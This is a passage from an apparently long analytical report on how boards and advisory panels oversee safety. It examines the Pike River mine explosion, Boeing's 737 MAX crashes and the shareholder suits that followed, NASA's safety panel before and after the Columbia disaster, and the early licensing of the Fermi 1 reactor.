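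The committee should have met twice a year, but its last meeting took place 13 months before the explosion, unless one counts the board meeting of 15 November. It had no meetings scheduled for 2011. Dow explained that the whole board had been taking more interest in safety. The company's risk policy also required a separate committee to oversee all its risks together, but the board never set one up.

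When the safety committee did meet, it relied on the safety manager, Neville Rockhouse. Dow saw no need to question other managers, since they could raise concerns with him, for example at company dinners or barbecues. The Otago Daily Times' *Pike River chairman criticises former chief executive* reported that Dow did not know Rockhouse felt short of resources and had resigned twice. Dow said Rockhouse could easily have told him. But a manager who complains to the chairman at a barbecue takes a personal risk that he would not take by answering a committee's question.

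The committee did recommend that outsiders audit the safety systems, but it agreed to wait when senior managers wanted the systems to settle into normal use first. This was a poor reason for delay, because new systems are the most likely to contain undiscovered faults.

### The insurer's survey and the compliance audit

Two outsiders examined the mine in 2010. One was Hawcroft Consulting International, which surveyed more than 150 mining and processing sites a year and was commissioned by the company's insurers. In its report, Hawcroft rated a methane explosion as "possible". It also repeated its 2009 advice that the company carry out a broad risk assessment to identify its main hazards. Management had yet to complete more specific assessments of hydro mining and gas ventilation.

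The directors knew about the survey, but Dow had not read the report, and management had not briefed the board on it. Dow told the commission that such a report would not normally come to the board or its safety committee.

Dow himself had helped bring about the other review. In August 2009 a professional colleague raised concerns with him about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed this with David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant, who suggested starting with an audit of whether the mine complied with the law. Dow referred Stewart to Whittall, then the general manager.

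Stewart visited the mine eight times between February and April 2010. He found inadequate stoppings, too little information about airflow and no remote gas monitoring connected to the control room. The mine also lacked stone dust barriers, which release inert dust to keep an explosion from spreading. He considered the ventilation shaft impractical as a second exit.

Dow later asked Stewart in conversation how the audit had gone, but he never asked for the reports. Dow told the commission that management had hired Stewart, and Stewart had not expected the reports to go to the chairman. Rockhouse did not see them either. The commission found no sign that management had responded to all of Stewart's points.

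Pike River's directors may not have faced the obstacles that Nalcor's did at Muskrat Falls, since Dow knew that both reviews existed and apparently only had to ask for them. Little in the reviews required a mining degree to understand. Any director could have recognized that the second exit was impractical, or asked management why the insurers' consultants had to repeat their advice.

### The coal the company had promised

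Pike River Coal had predicted that it would produce more than a million tonnes a year by 2008, but it had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total when the mine exploded. The company had no other mine and was borrowing to keep going. By September 2010, a damaged ventilation shaft and slow progress through difficult rock had also forced it to ask shareholders for more money, according to BusinessDesk's *Pike River taps mine manager Whittall as CEO*. Hydro mining was supposed to bring in the missing revenue.

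The commission concluded that the board's focus on production targets had set the tone for managers and their staff. The pressure shows in the company's decision to postpone better training. In mid-2010 the training coordinator designed a five-day induction for employees and contractors, because he thought contractors' training was deficient. Managers welcomed it but told him it would have to wait until the mine was in full production, which they expected in February 2011. Until then, contractors who came for less than five days could work underground after a two-hour induction. The commission's chapter on governance does not describe a meeting at which directors knowingly put production ahead of a safety measure.

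### "Church and state"

Dow compared the difference between governance and management to that between "church and state". On this view, the board appoints capable managers and lets them run the mine. When the commission's lawyers showed him records of dangerous gas levels, he said these were operational incidents for the site managers, and that he expected the managers to report them at the next board meeting. He said he had every confidence in them.

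The commission rejected the comparison. Managers had only the authority the board had delegated to them, so the board had to hold them "strictly and continuously to account". In its view, an alert board would have regularly commissioned independent audits. It said Dow assumed things were under control unless told otherwise, and found that this attitude had helped expose the workers to danger.

Accounts differ on how much Dow conceded. Barrett reported that Dow acknowledged the reporting system had failed. According to the commission, Dow accepted that many serious incidents had not reached the board, but did not accept that the systems were not working.

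On the day the report came out, lawyers for Dow, Meyer, Nattrass and Whittall issued a reply, *Royal Commission Report into the Pike River Mine Tragedy* (Minter Ellison Rudd Watts, 2012). In it, the three directors denied that the board had acted inappropriately and complained that it was being judged in hindsight. They said government inspectors and the union had known that the main fan was underground and had not objected to it on safety grounds. Their lawyers added that scores of consultants had advised the company and that White was a former deputy chief inspector of mines in Australia.

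The directors had a reasonable case on the fan, since a board without coal miners could hardly have been expected to know better if inspectors and experienced mining people had accepted its location. The commission also found that the Department of Labour, the regulator, had assumed the company was obeying the law despite ample evidence that it was not. The department could and should have prohibited mining.

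The hindsight argument is much weaker for the insurers' survey and Stewart's audit, because the company had them months before the explosion. White's experience does not help the directors' case much either, since he and Whittall both knew coal mining well and the mine still operated with one muddy sensor in its outgoing air.

### The duty of due diligence

The 1992 safety law placed the main duty on the company as employer. A court could convict a director only if the company had committed an offence and the director had "directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in, or participated in" it. The commission pointed out in *Improving corporate governance* that the law was, perversely, more likely to reach the director of a small firm who took part in daily decisions than directors of a large company who left those decisions to managers. Yet large companies may be the ones whose failures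 kill many people at once.

Britain's law also covered directors' neglect, but prosecutors had trouble proving neglect where a director had no personal duty. The commission preferred Australia's approach, which required company officers to exercise due diligence. Officers had to take reasonable steps to understand the business's hazards and to ensure that it had adequate resources and ways of verifying that it complied. The commission formally recommended only a review of directors' duties, because it had studied a single disaster and a new duty would affect every company.

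The Pike River prosecutions took place under the old law. The company, by then in receivership, was fined NZ$760,000 and ordered to pay NZ$3.41 million to the survivors and the families, according to al.nz's *Still questions about Whittall's $3.41m Pike deal*. Whittall faced 12 charges. WorkSafe, the new safety regulator, offered no evidence against him after he agreed to a payment of NZ$3.41 million, which came from directors' insurance. In 2017 the Supreme Court declared WorkSafe's decision unlawful (Courts of New Zealand, *Anna Elizabeth Osborne and Sonya Lynne Rockhouse v Worksafe New Zealand*, 2017). Nattrass later questioned why Whittall alone had taken the blame, RNZ reported in *Peter Whittall shouldn't have solely been blamed* (2018).

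The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 gave directors and other senior officers a personal duty of due diligence similar to Australia's. A director must take reasonable steps to learn about the company's operations and their hazards, and to make sure it has the resources to control them. The company must also have a process for receiving information about incidents and responding in time, and the director must verify that people use these resources and processes. Under this duty, Dow could not easily have argued that the outside reviews were a matter for management alone.

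An amendment narrowing the duty became law on 13 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 April 2027. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026) lists "narrower duties for landowners and officers" among its effects. New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026) describes the change as "clearer duties for directors", intended to let them concentrate on governance and leave day-to-day management to others. While the bill was before parliament, the EMA (2026), an employers' association, supported a clearer distinction between governance and management.

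The amendment's effect will depend largely on whether courts treat verification as governance or management. Dow treated checking on gas and ventilation as management's work, while the commission considered it part of governance. If courts agree with the commission, directors will still have to find out whether safety systems work. If their view is closer to Dow's, the amendment could weaken the part of the 2015 duty that Pike River's board most needed.

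The amendment could also help boards of dangerous businesses, because it requires companies to put the risks likely to cause the most serious harm, such as a methane explosion, ahead of minor ones. Firms with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only these critical risks. The EMA objected that a small firm can be as dangerous as a large one, and that minor injuries and near misses can help reveal a more serious problem.

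## Boeing 737 MAX: what the law asks of directors in a safety-critical company

New Zealand's 2015 law lets a regulator prosecute directors who fail to check on safety. Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law instead lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. Shareholders can expect to win only if the directors did not honestly try to supervise the company. Boeing's shareholders brought such a suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

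To settle the lawsuit, Boeing promised more engineering and safety experience on the board and regular reports to a safety committee. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had once asked BP for similar changes. Boeing's reforms were in place when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

Much of the evidence on the earlier board comes from an opinion of 7 September 2021 by Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. The directors had asked her to dismiss the shareholders' suit. At that stage a judge must accept the shareholders' specific allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour, so her opinion allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead without deciding whether it was true. But the shareholders had used their legal right to inspect company records before suing, and Boeing had given them more than 630,000 pages. Where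 these contained no sign that the board had discussed something, Zurn inferred that it had not.

### One sensor and two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose rise more readily in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

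MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could push again a few seconds after they released the switch.

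This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Before the first crash, Boeing's flight manuals did not describe how MCAS worked. After the second, regulators including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft worldwide.

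### What Boeing's directors discussed

According to the 2021 opinion, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no rule required management to report on it. When directors discussed the 737 MAX, they focused mostly on its costs, production schedule and competition with Airbus. When management mentioned safety to the board, it generally reported good news. Employees' safety complaints reached management but not the board.

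Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and board chairman, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash roughly a week after it happened. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, 25 days after the accident, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors considered an internal investigation and decided to wait until the regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate.

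While investigators worked to establish the cause of the crash, the directors had to decide whether Boeing should keep selling and supporting the aircraft. They had some reason to wait for the investigators' findings, and the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying. But they could have asked management whether one failed sensor could do the same thing on another flight. By late November, the press had reported enough about MCAS for someone with no engineering background to ask this.

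Zurn treated the Lion Air crash as a warning that the directors had ignored. She noted that David Calhoun, the lead independent director, later told journalists that the board had learned of the crash immediately and met very quickly. Since the records suggested otherwise, she inferred that the directors knew what they should have done. The directors objected in the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had only a partial record. They were confident that the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, would help them. The parties settled two months after the opinion, so no court tested this claim.

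### The directors' backgrounds

Boeing had thirteen directors when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. Muilenburg was an aerospace engineer. Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, Lawrence Kellner had been chief executive of Continental Airlines, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. Others had led insurers, an electricity company, and makers of drugs and medical devices. The board also included a former trade negotiator, a former White House chief of staff and Caroline Kennedy, a former ambassador.

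Boeing's board had more relevant experience than Nalcor's, and several members had worked in aviation or with other hazardous technology. Nothing in the records indicates that anyone was assigned to use that experience to oversee safety. Without safety reports, a director who had been an engine executive could oversee safety little better than one who had been an ambassador. It is unclear from the directors' backgrounds whether a board with more aircraft designers would have demanded such reports.

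### The Caremark duty

Delaware's rules on directors' duty to supervise are named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. The duty applies to directors of any Delaware corporation, including AI developers incorporated there. Directors can breach it by not trying to set up a system that informs them about central risks, or by having such a system but consciously failing to monitor what it reports, which includes ignoring clear warnings. A more extreme claim is that the directors knowingly had the company break the law for profit.

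Such a claim is hard for shareholders to bring because it belongs to the company. They must normally ask the board to sue, and directors are unlikely to want to sue themselves. To go ahead without asking, shareholders need specific facts indicating that most of the directors could not decide the matter impartially, for example because those directors face a substantial likelihood of being found liable.

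In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made the first part of the duty more concrete. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) recounts that three people died and that recalling every product brought the company close to bankruptcy. According to JD Supra, the lower court had dismissed the suit because it thought the complaint challenged how well the board's reporting system worked, not whether the board had one.

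The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no procedure for bringing problems to the directors' attention. Warnings had reached management but not the board, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) explains. The court did not accept Blue Bell's formal compliance with food safety regulations as evidence that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety.

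The law firm Skadden (2019) quotes the court's minimum requirement, that a board "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up reasonable monitoring. Directors have wide discretion over its design. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) plays down the decision's novelty and treats it as underlining an existing duty. The precedent was still very damaging for Boeing, because Zurn found much the same gaps in its arrangements for aircraft safety as the Supreme Court had found in Blue Bell's for food.

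Directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, which means knowing that they are not doing their job. The duty therefore requires neither expertise nor success. *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), an opinion in a later suit, explains that even gross negligence is not enough for a breach. A board with no engineers can meet the standard if it sincerely sets up a mediocre reporting system and reads the reports, while a board of engineers can fail it by never asking about safety. BP's board would probably have passed, since its safety committee at least received yearly reports. Pike River's directors would have had more difficulty because their safety committee had stopped meeting, but they could have pointed to their monthly operations reports.

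### The settlement

Boeing's insurers paid the company $237.5 million on the directors' behalf, according to ISS, which advises institutional investors. None of it went to the families of the dead, because the suit was about harm to the company. The shareholders' lawyers asked for almost $30 million in fees (Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*). Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022.

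The changes to the board went beyond what the Caremark duty requires. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the suit, lists them in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Boeing had to elect another director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with knowledge of these fields. The same person could no longer be both chief executive and chair. The heads of aerospace safety and compliance had to report to the Aerospace Safety Committee, which the board had set up in August 2019.

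For five years Boeing also had to employ an ombudsperson to whom staff could take safety concerns. The ombudsperson reported to the head of aerospace safety, a member of management. But a clause quoted by Ombuds Blog (2021) required the ombudsperson to meet the safety committee privately at least once a year. The ombudsperson could also go to the committee at any time if management was not dealing with a problem properly. The board could therefore hear about safety problems without relying on management's summaries.

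### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug flew off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 just after the plane reached 15,000 feet on its way out of Portland, Oregon, leaving a large hole in the side of the plane. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The NTSB traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To reach them, workers removed four bolts and opened the door plug. Nobody working that day had experience with this task. Workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check, and Boeing delivered the aircraft without the bolts.

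Unlike the 737 MAX's earlier fault, which was in the design of every aircraft, this one was a mistake on a single aircraft. No board could have been expected to spot it, but a board could have asked whether the factory reliably recorded the parts it removed.

### What the reformed board had heard

By this time Boeing's board had changed a great deal. Zurn found in 2026 that the board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee consisted of independent directors with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety, and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management was supposed to inform the committee or the full board of serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

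Directors received a good deal of information about factory risks. They knew that many experienced workers had left during the pandemic, that Spirit was delivering defective parts, and that workers were doing tasks out of sequence. In June 2023, management reported that the share of work that staff had to redo had risen by 2.4 per cent since 2022. Reports also covered tools and debris left in finished aircraft. Boeing tested its inspectors by hiding objects for them to find.

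The part of the reports most closely related to the door plug accident concerned manufacturing records. Workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that they have completed it, and some were doing this incorrectly. Management told the board's committees about its investigations, new training and better tracking. Yet according to the compliance report for 2023, the problem had remained "steady" since 2021 and the remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. BP's committee had also heard about persistent weaknesses for several years, but Boeing's directors at least learned that the remedies were not working.

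The board received much less information about parts being removed without a record, the failure that mattered at Renton. In a proposed 2024 plea agreement with Boeing, prosecutors said that the FAA had taken many formal or informal actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removing parts. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA, but according to Zurn, the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what these were about.

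An aviation expert would have understood immediately why an unrecorded removal is dangerous, but would first have needed to learn that removals were the problem. A lawyer or accountant on the board could have asked for a list of the FAA's notices by subject, with the repeated ones marked. The annual compliance report went to the audit committee, so the directors with the most safety experience may not have been its closest readers.

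The reforms made a clearer difference after the accident. The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and some of its members were due to join an inspection of the Renton factory on 18 January. In 2018, the directors waited 25 days for an optional call about a crash that killed 189 people. The board may have moved faster in 2024 partly because directors remembered the earlier crashes and because the FAA had grounded 171 aircraft within hours of the accident.

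### The expert panel of February 2024

Seven weeks after the door plug accident, a panel of outside experts reported to the FAA on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in 2020 because of the two crashes, and the panel began work in early 2023, so the review was not an investigation of the missing bolts. The panel read Boeing's documents, interviewed more than 250 people at the company, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

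The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had written extensive safety procedures, but many employees did not understand them or know how their own work fitted in. Some were unsure which reporting channel to use or doubted that it would protect them. The FAA delegates part of its inspection and certification work to a group of Boeing employees. The panel acknowledged that Boeing had reorganised this group to reduce interference from managers, but it still saw ways for managers to retaliate against the group's members, for example through decisions about pay and promotion.

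These findings cast doubt on one of the board's indicators. In December 2023 management told the safety committee that employees had filed fewer reports than in 2022 through Speak Up, Boeing's channel for safety concerns. The number alone does not show whether staff saw fewer hazards or were less willing to report them. The panel could look into this because its members spoke to employees directly and did not answer to Boeing's management. The ombudsperson could have given the board similar evidence, but the published accounts do not describe what that official told the committee.

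### The second lawsuit

On 24 January 2024 the FAA stopped Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. In March it completed an audit and alleged 97 breaches of its rules, several involving quality control at Boeing and Spirit. That summer Boeing decided to buy Spirit, partly to improve the quality of Spirit's parts.

The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement it made in January 2021 to resolve a criminal charge over the FAA's evaluation of the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 Boeing and the department signed a two-year non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families of crash victims. The proposed terms also required it to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, as Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing*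 reported.

Shareholders sued the directors again, and Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Over 95 pages, the plaintiffs listed risks that management had reported to the board and called them red flags. Zurn thought this came close to treating good reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Many of the reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. She concluded that the board did not have to step in on stamping because management was working on the problem.

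She also rejected the claim that the board had knowingly set production targets too high to meet safely. In a December 2022 presentation, management had rated staffing and quality as risks to the targets and postponed the date for reaching 38 aircraft a month from the end of that year to mid-2023.

The ruling does not mean the board supervised Boeing well, because the shareholders had to plead specific facts suggesting bad faith. A board that was merely too patient with management would still have won. A safety engineer would be more concerned than the court was about three years of "steady" stamping failures. But nearly every manufacturer's board receives defect reports, and if each report could make directors personally liable, management might well put less in writing.

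Investors have sued Boeing in federal court in Virginia over what it told them about safety, and that case was still pending when Zurn ruled.

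## NASA's safety panel and the Fermi reactor: specialists who could only advise

Boeing's reformed board combined aviation experience with the power to overrule management. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises the US space agency NASA, has always had plenty of expertise but never the power to stop a launch. According to Spaceflight Now, the panel wrote in March 2002 that its safety concerns had "never been greater". On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

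The experts on NASA's safety panel may have missed the fault that destroyed Columbia, or NASA may have listened to them and lacked the money to act. The disaster therefore does not prove that NASA ignored experts who had foreseen it. Giving the panel more power would have helped only if its members had recognised the danger and wanted to use that power.

### The panel's members and powers

Congress created NASA's safety panel after a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967. Its job was to review NASA's safety studies and flight plans and advise the agency's head, the administrator. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that up to four of the nine members could be NASA employees, though few had been in recent years. Most of the support staff worked for NASA. The members included engineers, scientists, retired military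 officers and former aerospace executives, according to CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*.

The panel seems to have had the access it needed. In a letter introducing the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (2002), its chairman, Richard Blomberg, thanked NASA and its contractors for their full cooperation and candour. According to its *Annual Report* (2000), the panel also followed up its advice by classifying NASA's response to each of the previous year's recommendations as open, continuing or closed. But if NASA left a recommendation open, the panel could only repeat it.

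### Warnings about an ageing shuttle

In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that NASA supervise its contractors much less. The safety panel objected that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed Kraft's advice and handed much of the work to a single contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), which recounts this dispute, describes the panel as "independent, but often not very influential".

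The panel was not always critical, however. In November 1996, as the new contract took effect, it concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Its overall assessment of NASA was still favourable in February 2000. The following month, a temporary team that NASA had set up after two close calls on a single shuttle flight reported that cost-cutting was eroding risk management and that managers were using past success to justify greater risks. This harsher assessment came from a team whose chairman ran one of NASA's own research centres.

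By 2001 the panel was much more worried. NASA had postponed or cancelled planned safety improvements, partly because it expected to replace the shuttle soon, but each replacement project failed. That September, Blomberg told a Senate subcommittee that NASA's investment in the shuttle did not match how long it was likely to stay in service (*Statement of Mr. Richard D. Blomberg*, 2001).

Blomberg made the argument more forcefully before a House subcommittee on 18 April 2002, less than three weeks after his term ended. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he said he was more concerned about the shuttle's safety than at any other time in his almost 15 years with the panel. He said the budget could not even keep the risk at its current level. He also said that launch equipment from the Apollo era was wearing out and that hiring freezes had left too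 few people with critical skills.

But he told the subcommittee that safety had not yet been compromised. His concern was "not for the present flight or the next or perhaps the one after that". Columbia's last mission was the fourth to launch after he spoke. NPR's *Prediction of Shuttle Problems Came True* (2003) reported that he had not expected a disaster so soon.

### Foam from a new tank

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Investigators concluded that the foam had breached the heat-resistant panels along the wing's front edge. During re-entry, extremely hot air entered through the hole and destroyed the wing from the inside.

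Blomberg did not mention foam in his 2002 testimony, and neither did the panel in its next annual report, which it wrote before the accident and published in March 2003. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the panel discussed cracks, leaks and other signs of deterioration in the 106-page report, and urged NASA to reconsider how it certified ageing systems as safe. But NASA used a new external tank for each flight, so the shuttle's age did not cause the foam to come off.

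The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) reports that the shuttle's original designers were extremely worried about debris and that the specification did not allow the tank to shed foam. Yet investigators found foam loss on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with adequate pictures, according to Spaceflight Now. On at least seven missions, foam had come off the part of the tank that shed the fatal piece, but NASA had not noticed every loss.

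After many flights without a disaster, managers began treating foam damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers repeated their earlier reasons for accepting foam loss at the readiness review for the next flight, and nobody mentioned the incident at the review for Columbia's flight. NASA's main problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, so the panel would have had trouble finding the full trend in NASA's records, much as Washington Metro's managers overlooked the increase in moving wheels. A specialist who went back to the specification could still have asked why the tank kept failing to meet it.

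### Where the general warning applied

But the panel had identified a real weakness that affected how NASA responded to the foam strike. Boeing, one of NASA's contractors, had recently moved the team that estimated debris damage from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did this analysis without guidance from California. They applied a computer model to a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. Neither they nor the programme's managers asked the more experienced engineers for help.

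The engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of Columbia's wing while it was in orbit, but managers refused to request them. The engineers needed the pictures to prove that the astronauts were in danger, but could not get them without that proof. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe, instead of engineers having to show that it was not.

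These events make Blomberg's warning about skills look perceptive, but it was too general to help anyone at the time. A manager who fully accepted it might have hired more engineers or delayed Boeing's move, but would still have had no particular reason to worry about foam.

### How much NASA listened

NASA's response to its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was mixed. The annual budget for shuttle improvements fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999, then rose to $379.5 million in 2002. NASA's budget request for 2003, however, cut planned five-year spending on the improvements by about a third. In November 2002 NASA moved money from the search for a shuttle replacement to the space station and the shuttle itself, which it planned to keep flying until at least 2010. In the covering letter of its *Annual Report* for 2002, the panel welcomed the longer planning period, which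 it had long requested. It is unclear how much its advice contributed to the change.

After the warning of March 2002, NASA removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants, and Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral, resigned in protest, according to *Experts fired after questioning safety* (Broad and Hulse, 2003). Some of those removed believed that NASA wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger members. Whichever explanation is right, a panel is not fully independent if the agency it criticises can remove its members.

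Giving the panel the power to stop launches would probably not have saved Columbia. The panel believed safety had not yet been compromised and did not know about the danger from the foam, so it had no reason to ground the shuttle. It might have threatened to stop launches to get more money for improvements, but these would not necessarily have included safer foam.

### An authority with its own engineers

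The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority rather than give the panel a veto. This permanent engineering organisation would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could permit exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse trends and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

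The proposal addressed the mistake of letting the shuttle programme decide for itself whether foam loss was acceptable. Under the proposal, an independent authority would have had to approve a formal exception to the rule against shedding or insist on a repair. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, whom Warwick quoted.

NASA already had a safety office that signed the certificate clearing each shuttle for flight. But the shuttle programme funded much of the safety organisation, and at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official worked for both the programme and the safety organisation that was supposed to check it. The safety organisation also lacked the means to do its own detailed analysis, so the signature offered little protection because the people signing could not find out whether what they signed was true.

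Judging by its own records, the programme granted exceptions easily. NASA tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review.

The investigators based their proposal on organisations that separated technical decisions from budgets and schedules. The US Navy's reactor programme, which Frank Bowman of the Baker Panel had once led, had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Walter Cantrell, a member of NASA's safety panel, briefed the investigators on the Navy's submarine safety programme. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The difference suggests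 that independent checks reduce failures, but the figures came from a briefing at an industry forum associated with the corporation, and military and commercial rockets may differ in other ways.

A task force supported by the RAND Corporation had suggested a similar arrangement in 2002, in which an independent safety body, NASA and the operating contractor would each hold one of three "keys" to a launch. The investigators considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations.

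### Resignations and a new charter

All nine members of the safety panel and its two consultants resigned in September 2003. The investigators had criticised the panel's lack of influence, while members of the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that it had missed signs of danger. The evidence supports both criticisms.

The panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, told NASA's administrator that the resignations would leave him and Congress free to reshape the panel (NASA, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign*, 2003). She also spoke of great frustration, according to CBS News. Since the accident, the panel had recommended a way for crews to escape and more independence for the safety officer responsible for each flight, but NASA had not been receptive. One member thought resigning was the "honorable thing" to do (*NASA safety panel members resign*, 2003). Another, Art Zygielbaum,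 said NASA was doing little to correct safety flaws on the space station, according to a press round-up by NASA Watch (2003).

NASA (2003) announced nine new members and a new charter that November. The panel began reporting quarterly in 2004, and a 2005 law required it to send its annual report to Congress as well as the administrator. By 2024 it was meeting in public every quarter, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Reporting to Congress makes it harder for NASA to conceal a warning, but the panel can still only advise. Congress had also heard Blomberg's testimony, and the subcommittee's chairman had responded by urging the administration to "get its act together in space", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This Time, Space Shuttle Concerns Will Be Heard*.

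The panel's February 2025 report covered NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars, the future of human spaceflight in low Earth orbit, and astronauts' health, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA safety panel releases annual report on space operations* (2025). In its next report, released on 25 February 2026, the panel returned to some of Blomberg's themes, warning that shortages of staff and money were combining with problems in purchasing and technical authority.

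SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. NASA was also buying flights as a service from companies, which made it less clear who was accountable for safety. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel asked NASA to rethink these contracts and strengthen its oversight.

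NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed the report. "Independent assessments like this will make NASA better," he said in a NASA statement, acknowledging that the agency had to "raise the bar" in areas including oversight. Brian Babin, who chairs the House committee responsible for NASA, also praised the panel. Neither statement shows that NASA will act on the advice. How many of the recommendations NASA carries out, and how quickly, will be better evidence.

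### Fermi 1 and the reactor safeguards committee

The specialists who reviewed the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor advised on a more definite decision. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the reactor near Monroe, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder reactor, which produces new fuel as it runs, and liquid sodium would cool it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for an opinion.

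In June the committee replied that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate at that site without endangering the public. A small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had partly melted the previous November, and researchers did not yet fully understand why it had become unstable. The committee also worried that melting fuel in such a reactor could collect in a way that set off a burst of power, which might break the containment building.

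The commission issued a construction permit in August anyway, but required the companies to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. Trade unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Two dissenting judges objected that once a company had invested millions in a reactor, it would be hard to refuse permission to run it. Newfoundland's government later faced similar pressure at Muskrat Falls, where cancelling the project became ruinous after the financing closed.

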